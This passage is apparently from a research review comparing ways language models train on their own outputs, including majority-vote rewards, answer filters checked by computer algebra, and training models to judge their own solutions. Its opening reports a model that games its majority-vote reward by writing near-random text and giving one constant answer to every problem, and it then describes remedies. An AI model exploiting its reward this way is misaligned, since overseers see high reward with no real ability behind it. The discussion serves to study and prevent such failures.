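The method worked well early in training. On two of three training sets, it matched reinforcement learning with the true answers, as measured on separate competition problems. At its best, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three. On the third set, DAPO, which contains about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy rose just as fast until between 400 and 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving it slowly. Accuracy also collapsed on an easier set when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

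During the collapse, the reward jumped to nearly its maximum. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal for their reward, because 32 identical answers always match the majority.

They found three ways to avoid it:

- Stopping early works if a small set of problems with known answers is available to show when accuracy peaks. One percent of the DAPO problems was enough.
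- Taking the majority answers from the original model, and never updating them, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. A constant answer then earns nothing on most problems.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three full passes and came close to the accuracy of training with true answers on the whole set. The researchers could identify easy problems without an answer key by how often the 32 answers agreed.

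The second remedy brings the method closer to a filter, since the model can no longer change the standard that determines its reward. Li and colleagues' procedure lies between the two. The verdicts are fixed within a round, and each round restarts from the original weights, so the model cannot drift as far. But each new round takes its data from the latest model, and responses that make agreement easier pass the filter more often and make up more of the next training set. Three rounds may have been too few for a complete collapse, and the plan-arithmetic results are consistent with an early stage of one.

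### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared several filters over five rounds of training. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school math problems and was trained on those that passed the filter. The strictest filter required a correct final answer and then checked the working with a computer-algebra program. It would reject a solution that stated 9 × 5 = 50, even if a later error made the final answer correct. It also checked for quantities that changed without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people.

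| Rule for keeping a solution | Needs known answers | Kept in round 1 | Accuracy: start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | No | 12.5% | 80.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 |
| Matches the majority answer | No | 80% | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Correct final answer | Yes | 78% | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 |
| Correct answer and sound steps | Yes | 52% | 80.5 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 |

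Filtering by the majority answer did almost as well as filtering by the correct answer. The difference was under one point in every round, smaller than the difference Zhang found between repeated tests of the same model. Five rounds of filtering by agreement therefore brought a lasting gain here, on problems the model could mostly solve already. But both filters stopped helping after the third round, and only the check on the steps continued to raise accuracy.

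The unfiltered model's decline is harder to interpret. It trained on one solution per problem, about a sixth as much data as the majority rule provided, so the two conditions differ in more than the filter. Each round also continued from the previous round's weights, which gives errors more opportunity to build up than restarting from the original model, as Li and colleagues did.

Zhang describes the correct answers that failed the check on the steps, about a third of the total, as lucky guesses. Some probably came from sound reasoning, because the check tracks quantities by matching names in the text and can confuse two different totals. It also lets some errors through, because about a fifth of solutions contained no arithmetic the program could read and passed that part of the check automatically. Even so, the result fits the earlier finding that a filter helps most when it uses evidence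 from outside the model.

### Training only the validator

Consistency fine-tuning trains both roles together, which makes it difficult to tell where an improvement comes from. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the roles by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models either only to solve math problems or only to judge their own solutions. Both kinds of training need known answers. For the models trained to judge, the answer key determines whether each verdict is right, and every batch contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a model that always says yes is right only half the time.

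Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve. Averaged over six sets of problems, the judging-trained and solving-trained models scored 21.7% and 20.2% at 1.5B, 29.5% and 28.5% at 3B, and 38.4% and 38.9% at 7B. The judging-trained models also wrote much shorter solutions, and the 7B one used about a quarter as many tokens as the solving-trained 7B model.

Training models to solve problems improved their judging much less. The 1.5B model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions was 45.6% at the start, 46.0% after training in solving, and 62.3% after training in judging. Training in solving made the 3B model worse at judging. The 7B model was the exception, with gains of 4.4 and 5.0 points.

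These results suggest another explanation for the improvement in Alpaca-30B's generator. Half of its training consisted of verdicts, and practice in giving verdicts may have improved its answers whether or not the filter selected better answers to imitate. The comparison with Chen and colleagues' models is imperfect, because they learned from an answer key and Alpaca learned from its own verdicts. Training one copy of a model on only the generator's half of each agreeing pair, and another on only the validator's half, would show how much each contributes.
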